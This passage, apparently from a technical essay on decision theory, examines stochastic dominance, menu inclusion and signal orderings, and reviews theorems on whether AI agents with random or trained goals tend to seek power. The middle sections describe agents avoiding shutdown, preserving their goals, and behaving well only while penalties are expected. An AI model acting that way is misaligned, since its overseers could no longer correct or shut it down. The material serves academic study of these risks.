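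Proposition 4 restores a strict advantage under a stronger condition. If some relabeling of the outcomes puts the smaller menu in the *interior* of the larger one, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger. Suppose the smaller menu is a single lottery that gives Lyon a probability of 0.6, Marseille 0.3 and Nice 0.1. The larger menu starts from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the same cities and lets the agent move up to 0.05 of probability from any city to any other. Swapping Lyon and Nice turns the single lottery into the larger menu's starting point, which is in its interior.

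All agents that prefer Nice to Lyon choose the larger menu. So do agents that prefer Lyon to Nice by less than a tenth of the gap between their best and worst cities, because the freedom to move 0.05 of probability between cities is worth more to them than the better starting odds. An agent that cares only about Lyon chooses the smaller menu, which gives it Lyon with probability 0.6 instead of 0.15. If each city's utility is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the agent chooses the larger menu about 53% of the time. Proposition 4 guarantees that this figure is above 50% for every distribution Tarsney allows, but not how far above.

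### A pair of menus that no complete ranking can settle

Proposition 5 shows that no single measure of power ranks every pair of menus and always gives the higher rank to the one that random agents are more likely to choose. Such a measure would be more useful, but it can't exist because knowing that all outcomes are alike in advance doesn't settle some choices.

With four outcomes, the proof compares two menus. The "veto" menu lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The "boost" menu lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

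| Agent's utilities for the four outcomes | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is content with all but one outcome prefers the veto, since it can avoid that one, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the boost. In general, the veto is better exactly when the utilities of the two middling outcomes add up to more than those of the best and the worst.

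Both kinds of agent are compatible with symmetry, because an observer may have no idea which outcome is the odd one out. Nearly all agents will take the veto if nearly all are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Ranking either menu first would therefore be wrong about one of these populations, and ranking them equal would be wrong about both.

Tarsney mentions one natural candidate for a complete measure. It takes the highest probability that the agent could give to each set of outcomes and averages these probabilities over all the sets. Both menus score 31/48, or about 0.65, on this measure, although one population almost always takes the veto and the other almost never does.

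An observer who doesn't know what the agent wants could still make progress by knowing only whether it finds most outcomes acceptable or just a few. That is much less information than the agent's full goal, but it has to come from evidence about the agent or how people made it.

### Counting rewards in a decision process

Researchers in reinforcement learning proved theorems of this kind before Tarsney's paper. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it. Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, in which the agent moves between states, its action determines the chances of reaching each next state, and each state carries a reward.

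*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example based on Pac-Man. The player can die to a nearby ghost, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death is best in two of them, and surviving is best in the other four. The counts are the same for any three different utilities, however far apart they are.

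Turner and colleagues extend the count to processes that go on indefinitely. In their main example, the agent can shut down, go left or go right, and it can't reverse that choice. The right side has two states, and the agent can stay in either. The left side also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them and can be in the other at most every second period.

Suppose the agent cares about its average reward over an endless future, and each of these four states and the shutdown state has a different whole-number reward from 0 to 4. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards. Going right is the only best choice in 56 of them, going left in 30 and shutting down in 28, and the best choice is tied in the other six. Shutting down is strictly worse than carrying on in 90 of the 120.

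At least as many permutations of any reward function favor right as favor left, because the right side contains a copy of the left side and more. Whenever left is strictly better than right, swapping the rewards of matching states makes right strictly better, so each permutation that favors left is paired with a different one that favors right. Turner and colleagues prove this for every discount rate, which sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. They acknowledge that the required symmetries are hard to satisfy.

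A further result needs less symmetry but applies only to agents that maximize average reward. For most permutations of any reward function, such an agent doesn't stay forever in a given state if it could stay in others instead. Shutdown is usually a state with no exit, so the agent tends to avoid it. The result is about where the agent settles, so a robot could still idle in the center of a room for a while.

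Turner and Tadepalli then show when the majority is larger. Suppose that for every goal under which the agent picks an option in set A, there are n permuted goals under which it picks one in set B, and that these permuted goals never coincide. Then at least n times as many permutations lead to B as to A. The theorem requires only that changing the goal redirects the agent's behavior in this way, so the agent doesn't have to be optimal. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that always presses the same button, or a learning algorithm too weak to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, which stays there whatever the reward.

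In that game, the likelihood of climbing down also depends on whether rewards attach to actions or to later results. The player has five possible first actions. If rewards attach to actions, four times as many permutations favor one of the other actions as favor climbing down. But if rewards attach to later results and the player dies unless it climbs down, most permutations favor climbing down, because that is the only way to reach most of the results.

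An action that leads to more power can be optimal for only a minority of goals. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by the average reward an agent could obtain from it across many goals. They describe a case in which one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of goals. From the stronger position, the agent can reach every place where it could settle from the weaker one, but for most goals going through the stronger position is a detour.

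Tarsney objects that these theorems rely on fairly specific assumptions about both goals and environments, in particular that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards collected over time. The permuted relations don't require that assumption, but they give less information about any particular environment.

### Goals that survive training

Training makes an AI agent less likely to end up with goals that would have made it behave badly in training, so its goals aren't a random shuffle of rewards. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine how much of the counting result still holds for trained agents.

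They assume that the agent learns some goal for which its behavior in training was optimal. Several goals usually fit. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the trained agent enters a new situation in which one action shuts it down and the others lead only to states it never visited in training. The proof has three steps.

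1. Rewards in states the agent never visited had no effect on its behavior in training. Swapping any two of them therefore gives another goal that fits the training equally well.
2. Take a goal for which shutdown is best, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent could visit again and again. The agent could collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the same reward repeatedly in the other state. If it is patient enough, it now prefers to avoid shutdown.
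3. If n states can play this role, each goal that favors shutdown corresponds to n different goals that favor avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

With nine such states, the share is at least 90%. Training doesn't reduce it, because all the swaps happen where training never reached.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that rewards are never negative. If every visit to a state gave a reward of −1, shutting down would give −1 in total while carrying on would give −1 again and again, so the agent would rather shut down. Another is that none of the states the agent can reach are familiar from training, a much bigger change than most agents meet in deployment. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions.

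The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from all those that fit. A goal such as "be shut down when asked" might be much easier to learn than a goal with arbitrary rewards in each unfamiliar state, or much harder. Krakovna and Kramar present this assumption as a simplification and ask for work on how likely it is to hold. Until someone does that work, we can't treat the 90% share of goals on the list as the probability that a trained agent will avoid shutdown.

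### When desires are random draws

Gallow puts a probability distribution directly over goals. Each possible world's utility is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around its average, and that average is the same for every world. For any two acts in any one-off decision, the agent is then exactly as likely to prefer the first to the second as the reverse. This is because reflecting every utility around the average turns each goal that favors one act into an equally likely goal that favors the other.

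If goals are random, then, an observer can predict a choice between two single acts no better than chance. With three or more acts, some can be slightly more likely to be best than others. If the utilities come from the same bell curve, and no world could result from two different acts, an act is more likely to be best if it leaves less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to one world for certain, and a third leads to one of two further worlds with equal probability. The third act is best for about 30% of goals and each of the certain acts for about 35%. The third act's value is the average of two utilities, so it is less often extreme, and an act usually needs a fairly extreme value to be best.

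Gallow also proves that when no two acts could lead to the same world, each of n acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three acts, this minimum is 25%, so an observer can't confidently rule out any of them.

An observer can predict more when an agent decides in stages. Suppose an agent sees a different prize on each of ten days and can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If it cares only about which prize it gets, it takes the first day's prize only if that prize is the best of the ten, so it waits with probability 90%. The counting argument applies again here, and it gives a strong prediction because taking the prize leads to one result while waiting keeps nine possible.

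A similar argument supports one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's present goals. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between a and b, or change them so that it will certainly choose a. If it also cares about whether its desires changed, "a after a change" is a separate outcome. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves only the third. If the three utilities come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

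Gallow finds no such general tilt toward survival, resources or self-improvement. A tilt toward having more choices later can favor risking death. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1-in-6 chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. Many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so, other things equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Turner and colleagues' agents tend to avoid shutdown because in their examples only shutdown leads to states with no exit, whereas here the safe option also closes off further choices.

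### From what would help to what an agent will do

Thorstad's distinction between what would help with a goal and what an agent will pursue also applies to these theorems. A count of permuted rewards is evidence about goals, and an observer who uses it to predict agents has to assume that an agent could easily have ended up with the permuted goals.

Thorstad's example is a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or to rob, blackmail or murder her. The person values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to reassign the four numbers, 18 make one of the crimes the best option. This doesn't give the person a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because their values came from upbringing and reasoning, not from shuffling numbers. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the fraction without making the person any more dangerous.

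A second objection is that the results depend on what the theorems count as separate states. The shutdown state could be replaced with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. In the Pac-Man example, splitting death into eight screens would make dying best for eight tenths of the permutations instead of a third.

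If the theorem's defenders accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they abandon the assumption that every permutation of rewards is equally likely, which the original argument about shutdown depends on.

The best reply is probably to accept that states inside Dreamland are alike and argue that states outside it differ in more of the ways agents care about. An agent trained to do things in the world is likely to have goals about buildings, money or people, and those vary much more outside Dreamland than inside. This is plausible, but it relies on a claim about what training makes agents care about instead of on ignorance of the agent's goals.

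Defenders can similarly concede that the criminal permutations are a poor guide to a person whose upbringing worked, such as Thorstad's old lady. Turner and colleagues already accept that observers have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their result describes what to expect of an arbitrary reward function without such information, and they add that good specifications may be hard to find. The permutations are a better guide to an AI agent whose training failed in ways that nobody can predict, although even those failures needn't be uniformly random.

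An aversion to seeking power could also make the predictions wrong. Tarsney replies that an observer who knows nothing about an agent should think an intrinsic attraction to power as likely as an intrinsic aversion. The two possibilities would then roughly cancel, and agents might still choose the more powerful position more often than not. This argument depends on the observer's ignorance, so it no longer holds if developers deliberately train an aversion into the agent.

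Some arguments for expecting agents to seek power don't rely on random goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such a goal would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior. It would therefore earn high rewards, which would strengthen the goal. If this is right, the share of trained agents that seek power could be higher than any estimate based on counting permutations.

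Training could also have the opposite effect. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) predicts that capable planning agents with problematic objectives will, by default, act on incentives to seek power. But it also considers the objection that evolution often selected directly for power-seeking in humans, whereas developers would try to train it out of AI systems and might not find that very hard. These arguments lead to opposite predictions about the same training process, which can be tested on real agents.

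## Counting how often randomly drawn options are ranked

Tarsney conjectures that one real menu will rarely include another. How often this happens is easiest to calculate for options drawn at random. The result is a baseline, and the frequency for real menus may be well above or below it.

### Two random lotteries

If two lotteries over the same ten amounts of money are drawn at random, with every way of dividing the probability among the amounts equally likely, first-order dominance ranks them with probability 1/5. Fried (2019) proved in *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable* that the probability is 2/m for m outcomes, provided that every agent in the class ranks the outcomes in the same order.

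Fried's proof is a fairly intricate induction, but a shorter argument shows where the number comes from. The earlier lotteries A and D pay 20, 10 or 0 dollars, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for D. A's probabilities minus D's, from the highest payoff to the lowest, are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. The running totals of these differences are A's lead over D in the chance of paying at least 20, at least 10 and at least 0 dollars. One lottery dominates if the lead never changes sign. The next step is to rotate the differences by moving the first one to the end.

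| Differences, from the highest payoff down | Running totals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.2, +0.1 | +0.1, −0.1, 0 | Unranked |
| −0.2, +0.1, +0.1 | −0.2, −0.1, 0 | D dominates |
| +0.1, +0.1, −0.2 | +0.1, +0.2, 0 | A dominates |

The same thing happens with any m differences that add up to zero, leaving aside ties. The running total has a single lowest point. If we start just after that point, the total stays above zero until the end. If we start anywhere else, the total is below zero when it reaches that point. So A dominates in exactly one of the m rotations and, by the same reasoning about the highest point, D dominates in exactly one. Rotating both lotteries together gives an equally likely pair, so the probability of a ranking is 1/m + 1/m, or 2/m.

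*Relative volume of comparable pairs under semigroup majorization* (Cunden, Czartowski and colleagues, 2024) proves the same formula for every continuous distribution that treats the outcomes alike, not only the uniform one. The proof uses a theorem about random walks, which also implies that with ten outcomes, and so nine thresholds to compare, A is equally likely to lead at any number of thresholds from none to nine. One lottery therefore leads at all nine in one draw out of five. If the comparisons were separate coin tosses, that would happen once in 256 draws. It happens more often because a lottery that is ahead at one threshold is usually ahead at the next.

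Allowing small exceptions to dominance adds only a little. For uniform draws over ten outcomes, the formula of Cunden and colleagues implies that B has at least 90% of A's chance of reaching every level in 19% of draws, compared with 10% for full dominance. Narrowing the class to agents that dislike risk can help too. With three equally spaced payoffs, first-order dominance ranks two thirds of random pairs and second-order dominance ranks five sixths. (Three different differences can come in six orders. First-order dominance leaves two of them unranked, and second-order dominance leaves one.)

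Fried also studied the likelihood-ratio order, which is much stricter. It ranks A above B only if the ratio of A's probability to B's never falls as the outcomes get better. This is the ranking that still holds no matter which outcomes the agent later learns are impossible. With m outcomes, the ratios can come in m! equally likely orders, and only the rising and falling orders give a ranking. The probability that two randomly drawn options are ranked is therefore 2/m!, which is one in 1,814,400 for ten outcomes.

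### Options with several attributes

Suppose that options differ in d attributes, such as speed, reliability and cheapness, and that everyone in the class wants more of each. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good on every attribute. If the attributes are independent and A and B are two randomly drawn options, A is ahead on every attribute with probability (1/2)^d, and B is ahead on every attribute with the same probability. The pair is therefore ranked with probability 2^(1−d).

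A large menu gives the ordering more chances to rule something out. With two attributes, sort the options from best to worst on the first. The option in position k is undominated only if it is the best of the first k on the second attribute, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of undominated options among N is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

which is about 5.2 for 100 options. With a third attribute, the option in position k has to be undominated among the first k on the other two attributes. The probability of that is the expected number for two attributes and k options, divided by k. Repeating this step gives the number for any d. For large N it grows like (ln N)^(d−1)/(d−1)!.

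| Attributes | Share of pairs ranked | Chance that one of 100 options beats all the others | Expected undominated options among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.01% | 14.3 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.000001% | 43.9 |
| 10 | 0.2% | Practically zero | 93.8 |

With two attributes and 100 options, coverage is only 1%, so an observer can almost never name the option the agent will take. But the exclusion share is about 95%, so the observer can usually narrow the choice to about five options. Even with a million options, about 14 would remain. With ten attributes and 100 options, however, the ordering excludes only about six.

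### Majorization and random signals

Majorization compares how concentrated two distributions are, regardless of which outcomes they favor. One list of probabilities majorizes another if, after both are sorted from largest to smallest, its largest entry is at least as large, the sum of its two largest entries is at least as large, and so on. Massri, Bellomo and colleagues (2020) give an unranked pair in *Extremal elements of a sublattice of the majorization lattice and approximate majorization*: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). Neither list majorizes the other, because the first has the larger top entry but its top two add up to 0.9, compared with 0.95 for the second. Lists with only two entries can always be ranked, but Lando and Oliveira (2026) point out in *Nonparametric tests for stochastic dominance between linear combinations of risks* that unranked pairs are common among longer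 lists.

Suppose an agent may choose which outcome gets which of the listed probabilities. One list majorizes another exactly when the agent could produce the second by randomizing among rearrangements of the first, so majorization amounts to menu inclusion. Tarsney's "veto" and "boost" menus are of this kind. The veto's probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and the boost's are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Neither menu includes the other, because the boost has the larger first entry but the veto's top three entries have the larger sum (1 instead of 5/6).

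Majorization is also a special case of the Blackwell order. Suppose that two tests each give one of three readings, and that a sound machine produces each reading equally often on both. A faulty machine produces them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the first test, and 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05 on the second. Noise that turned the first test into the second would have to change the first list into the second while keeping a sound machine's readings uniform. Noise that keeps a uniform distribution uniform is equivalent to a random rearrangement of the readings. So when one of two states gives uniform readings on both tests, one test ranks above the other exactly when its list of probabilities for the second state majorizes the other test's list.

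These two tests are therefore unranked. An agent that stops the machine on one reading raises a false alarm a third of the time, and it catches 70% of faults with the first test and 60% with the second. If it stops on either of two readings, it raises a false alarm two thirds of the time, and it catches 90% of faults with the first test and 95% with the second.

Two long random lists are very unlikely to be ranked. One theorem of this kind comes from quantum physics. Suppose two distant laboratories share an entangled state and want to convert it into another state. Each can act only on its own part, and they can communicate only by ordinary means. Michael Nielsen proved in 1999 that they can be sure of succeeding exactly when a list of numbers describing the second state majorizes the list for the first. He also conjectured that, for two random states, the probability that this condition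 holds goes to zero as the lists get longer. Jain, Kwan and Michelen proved the conjecture in *Entangled states are typically incomparable* (2024).

By symmetry, either list is equally likely to be ahead in any single comparison of sums. If L comparisons are almost independent, a given list is ahead in all of them with probability about 2^(−L), which approaches zero as L grows. For entangled states, the sums are hard to work with because the numbers in a list repel one another and barely fluctuate. Jain and colleagues instead add up a convex function of each entry. If one list majorizes another, its total must be at least as large for every convex function. They choose polynomials of rapidly increasing degree, which put more and more weight on the largest entries, and show that the resulting comparisons are almost independent.

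In the machine example, a convex function corresponds to a decision an agent might use the test to make. A proof of this kind involves finding many decisions for which knowing the better test for one gives almost no information about the better test for the others.

The theorem about entangled states doesn't give a rate, but for lists of length n drawn uniformly, Jain and colleagues show that the probability of a ranking is at most a constant times (n/log n)^(−1/16). The lists would have to be more than 65,000 times longer to halve this bound. Earlier numerical experiments suggest that the true probability falls like n^(−0.41), in which case lists about five times longer would halve it.

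Two unranked tests can still be very similar. Cunden and colleagues prove that as two uniform lists get longer, the sums for one become very likely to be within any chosen percentage of the sums for the other, although the convergence is slow. Two random tests with a great many readings would therefore catch almost the same share of faults at every false-alarm rate. The Blackwell order couldn't predict which test an agent would take, but the agent would gain little from choosing carefully.

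### Options that no goal makes best

When options have many attributes, an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can usually rule out few of them. Suppose that each option has 50 attributes, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a goal gives each attribute a positive or negative weight. One goal that favors a particular option uses that option's own scores as the weights. The option's value is then the sum of its squared scores, which is about 50, while a rival's value is typically within about 7 of zero. The chance that a given rival has a higher value is less than one in 67 million. So even among a million options, at least 98% would be best for some goal.

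That class includes goals under which having less of some attributes is better. If we exclude those goals, we can still build a goal that favors a given option by using only its above-average scores as weights and ignoring the rest. This gives the option a smaller advantage, but on a menu of 100 options with 50 attributes, at least 98% of the options are still best for some goal.

With fewer attributes, the exclusion share can depend heavily on which goals are in the class. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) shows that even with two attributes, the number of undominated results can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a plan. For example, if an agent can add 1/2 to either attribute at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and half as much at each later step, there are 1,024 possible results after ten steps. None dominates another, because the two attributes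 always add up to the same total, so a result with more of one has less of the other.

If the class contains every goal that increases in both attributes, each of the 1,024 results is the unique best for some goal, such as one that only requires reaching at least that result's level on both attributes. If the class contains only weighted sums, the only results that are ever the unique best are the two in which the agent adds to the same attribute every time.

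### Policies that some reward makes optimal

A policy specifies what an agent does in every state of a decision process. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and with 64 states and five actions the number has 45 digits.

If rewards can depend on both the state and the action, the exclusion share among policies is zero. A proof in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses a reward of 0 for an approved action and −1 for any other. Any chosen policy is optimal if the only approved action in each state is the one that policy takes. This reward depends only on the current state and action, unlike the goals about whole histories that were used earlier to fit any behavior.

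When rewards depend only on the state, nearly all of an agent's possible paths can be excluded. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers an environment in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. The only undominated paths go straight to some state and stay there. With four states, fixed policies can produce 49 different paths from a given starting point, and only four are undominated, so the exclusion share is 92%. With ten states, only ten of about 8.9 million paths are undominated.

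Rewards built from a few features fall between these extremes. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, generated random decision processes whose rewards were known only to lie within certain limits, and counted the policies optimal for at least one permitted reward. With 64 states, the average count was 2 when two numbers determined the reward, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. The number of states had much less effect. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no features, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from about 3 to 11.

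Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, used the same general setup with five actions and found an average of 10,697 policies for 64 states and four reward dimensions, about a thousand times the earlier figure. One possible reason is that Regan and Boutilier counted two dimensions for each yes-or-no feature, one for the reward with the feature and one for the reward without it. Only the difference between the two rewards affects which policy is best, so their four dimensions represent only two tradeoffs. In both studies, the optimal policies are a tiny share of all possible policies, but the gap between the counts makes it hard to use either as an estimate for other environments.

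In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested whether some reward could make every policy in a chosen set exactly optimal and every other policy worse. For each setting they sampled 200 random sets, usually in environments with four states and three actions, and used linear programming to look for such a reward. In nearly all settings, some sets had no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became more different from one another.

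This share can't be converted into the share of single policies that are excluded, because a chosen set can fail even when each policy in it is optimal for some reward. It does show that an agent's indifference has to follow a pattern. Suppose an agent visits two rooms and can press a red or a blue button in each. If "red then blue" and "blue then red" are both optimal, either button must be optimal in either room, so "red then red" and "blue then blue" are optimal too. No reward for individual button presses can therefore make pressing each button exactly once the agent's only optimal behavior.

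The pattern depends on the goal being a single reward number. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that rewards with several dimensions can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

### How real options differ from random ones

Real attributes are rarely independent. A well-made machine may be faster, quieter and more reliable than a badly made one, and such correlation makes rankings more common. Suppose half of the variation in each attribute comes from overall quality and the other half is specific to that attribute. The difference between options A and B on each attribute is then a shared part plus a separate part. A is ahead on every attribute only if its lead in quality exceeds its worst separate shortfall. If all the parts follow the same distribution, this has probability 1/(d+1) for d attributes. The same is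 true for B, so the ordering ranks 2/(d+1) of pairs. For ten attributes that is 18%, compared with 0.2% when they are independent.

Tradeoffs have the opposite effect. If two attributes follow bell curves with a correlation of −0.9, the ordering ranks only about 14% of pairs instead of half. If every option divides the same fixed budget between two attributes, the ordering ranks no pairs.

People and programs also remove bad options before a choice is made. A shop may drop products nobody buys, and a planning program may discard inferior plans early. If the dominated options are removed from 100 random options with two attributes, about five remain, and none of them is ranked above another. An observer who sees only those five will measure a coverage of zero, although the ordering has already eliminated about 95 options. Menus can also contain more dominated options than chance would produce,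 for example when a seller adds a worse offer to make another look attractive.

The number of outcomes, m, depends partly on how the observer records them. Recording payoffs in cents instead of dollars makes m a hundred times larger, so the formula 2/m gives a probability a hundred times smaller. But if every payoff is a whole number of dollars, the change of units doesn't affect which real lotteries dominate which. The formula applies to lotteries that spread their probability without regard to the order of the payoffs, and few investments, wages or insurance policies do that.

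## Features of an environment that make the orderings decisive

Orderings rank few pairs of randomly drawn options when the options differ in many respects. They can rank more in a real environment, where an agent may face other risks at the same time, repeat a measurement, trade what it has for something else, or reinvest over a long period. Under the right conditions, each of these leads agents with different goals to make the same choice where they would otherwise differ.

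### Background noise

A coin toss that wins 11 dollars or loses 10 gains 50 cents on average. First-order dominance doesn't rank it against doing nothing, because an agent that can't afford any loss refuses it and an agent that urgently needs 11 dollars accepts it. Background noise can make it possible to rank the two options. This noise is risk that is independent of the choice and adds to the result whichever option the agent takes, such as an investor's gains and losses on other holdings.

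Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) proved in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that if lottery X has a higher average than lottery Y, some independent noise makes X plus the noise first-order dominate Y plus the noise. If X's average isn't higher, no noise does this. A single source of noise can also rank a list of bounded lotteries with different averages. Every agent that wants more money then picks the one with the highest average, so coverage on that list is 100%.

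The toss dominates doing nothing if it improves the agent's chance of reaching every level of final wealth. For any given level, the toss matters only if the noise alone would leave the agent close to it. An agent up to 11 dollars short reaches the level by winning, and an agent less than 10 dollars above it falls below by losing. Since winning and losing are equally likely, the toss improves the agent's chance whenever the noise is more likely to leave it in the 11 dollars below the level than in the 10 dollars above. Noise spread almost evenly over those 21 dollars meets this condition because the lower interval is wider.

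This condition is hardest to satisfy far below the noise's average, where the noise is more likely, per dollar, to land in the 10 dollars above the level than in the 11 below. Noise with a fixed limit always fails the condition there. If the noise can't cost the agent more than 1,000 dollars, adding the toss creates a chance of losing 1,010, so an agent that would be ruined by losing more than 1,000 refuses the toss.

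Normally distributed noise has no limit, but its tails are too thin to settle the choice for every goal. With a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars, taking the toss raises the chance of ending up below any level more than about 9,000 dollars under the average. The noise goes that low less than once in a billion billion draws, but some goals give enormous weight to such losses. For example, an agent whose utility for wealth w is −e^(−w/100) refuses the toss when there is no noise. Adding independent noise multiplies its expected utility from both options by the same number, so it still refuses as long as that number is finite.

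Thick-tailed noise can give both options an expected utility of minus infinity for this agent. The agent is then excluded from the comparison, because dominance counts only utility functions with well-defined expectations. Thick tails therefore produce agreement partly by excluding the most cautious agents, but they also change some agents' choices. An agent that has the same utility function down to some huge loss, and regards all larger losses as equally bad, still has a well-defined comparison and takes the toss.

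### How much noise the coin toss needs

The Laplace distribution has tails just thick enough. Its density is highest at the center and falls by a factor of e (about 2.72) for every s dollars away from it, where s is the scale.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) gives a sufficient condition for dominance, the Upper Bound Theorem. Compared with doing nothing, a fair coin toss that wins 11 dollars or loses 10 raises the chance of ending up with at least a given amount by 1/2 over an 11-dollar range, and lowers it by 1/2 over a 10-dollar range. The total gain is 5.5 and the total loss is 5, a ratio of 1.1. The toss dominates if the noise's density always changes by a factor of less than 1.1 between points up to 21 dollars apart, the gap between the best and worst results. For Laplace noise with scale s, this means e^(21/s) < 1.1, so any scale above about 220 is enough.

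The true threshold is half that. At any level more than 10 dollars below the center, taking the toss multiplies the chance of finishing at or below that level by

(e^(−11/s) + e^(10/s)) / 2.

With a scale of 50, the factor is 1.012, so the toss makes bad results more likely. With a scale of 200, the factor is 0.9989, so the toss makes them slightly less likely. For example, the chance of finishing 100 dollars or more below the center falls from 30.33% to 30.29%. The factor equals 1 at a scale of about 110, or a standard deviation of 156 dollars.

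*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version. It measures a gamble's riskiness by the number R for which the average of e^(−X/R) is 1. It measures the size of the noise by how slowly the noise's density rises relative to its own height. For Laplace noise, this size is the scale. Accepting a gamble with a positive average is dominant whenever its riskiness is no greater than the size of the noise. Riskiness is roughly the variance divided by twice the average gain, or 110.25 for the toss. Multiplying the stakes by ten therefore multiplies the required noise by ten. Cutting the average gain to a tenth has roughly the same effect, so a toss for +10.10 or −10 needs a scale of about 1,010.

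These amounts are much smaller than those in the original proof. For a toss that wins 12 dollars or loses 10, Pomatto and colleagues constructed noise with a standard deviation of 3,525 dollars, but Laplace noise with a standard deviation of only about 85 dollars is enough. Even normal noise works if the agent's wealth can't fall below some floor, because the far lower tail of the noise then makes no difference. With average wealth of 100,000 dollars and a floor of zero, Mu and colleagues calculate that normal noise with a standard deviation of 3,319 dollars is enough for the toss that wins 11 dollars or loses 10.

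Long shots need far more noise to dominate. Suppose a one-dollar ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 2 million dollars, for an average gain of a dollar, twice that of the toss. The ticket can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than one in a million. Its price lowers that chance whenever the noise leaves the agent less than a dollar above the level. Near the center of Laplace noise with scale s, the probability of this is about 1/(2s). By Tarsney's Lower Bound Theorem, which generalizes this comparison, the ticket can't dominate unless s is above about 500,000. The actual threshold is about 1.25 million.

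Moderate noise leaves few ordinary gambles unranked. Tarsney considers an option that causes one death with probability 1/2 and saves two lives with probability p. Its expected value is positive when p is above 0.25. Under Laplace noise with a scale of about 167 lives, it dominates doing nothing when p is above about 0.2523, so agents can disagree about it only when p is between 0.25 and about 0.2523.

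### What the noise theorems presuppose

All these results assume that there is one quantity that agents with any goal in the class prefer more of. An agent that wants to finish with exactly 90 dollars is outside the class, and no amount of noise will make its preferences match the others'. Noise in money also doesn't help to rank more money against more free time. The noise must be independent of the option and add to its result, so the theorems don't apply if a gamble tends to pay badly when the agent's other investments do.

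Tarsney argues that an agent that cares about the total amount of value in the world always has enough noise. It doesn't know how much value already exists, and this uncertainty is enormous compared with the effect of most of its choices. An agent that cares only about finishing a task in a closed test environment may have almost no noise.

The amount of noise needed for the orderings to settle a choice grows with the stakes, so noise mostly helps them settle small choices. A household's ordinary financial risk may be enough to settle whether to accept a coin toss for 11 dollars, but not whether to move abroad.

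The agent also has to take the noise into account. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of clients of a US bank, with median wealth above 10 million dollars, in which 71% turned down a hypothetical coin toss that would win them 550 dollars or lose them 500. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 7,785 dollars would make accepting dominant, and people this rich probably face more risk than that. They probably considered the toss on its own, which economists call narrow framing. If an agent did the same, an observer who added up its risks would predict the wrong choice, even if the theorem is correct.

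### Repeated measurements

Repeated readings can make the ordering of signals decisive, as noise does for lotteries. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound. A steady test gives the right answer 90% of the time. An all-or-nothing test gives the right answer with certainty half the time and a blank otherwise. The Blackwell order doesn't rank the tests when each is read once, because an agent that just has to guess prefers the steady test, while an agent that will act only if it is certain prefers the all-or-nothing test.

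With several independent readings, someone using the steady test goes with the majority, and someone using the other test has to guess only if every reading is blank.

| Readings of each test | Wrong guesses, steady test | Wrong guesses, all-or-nothing test | Blackwell order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | Unranked |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.56% | Unranked |
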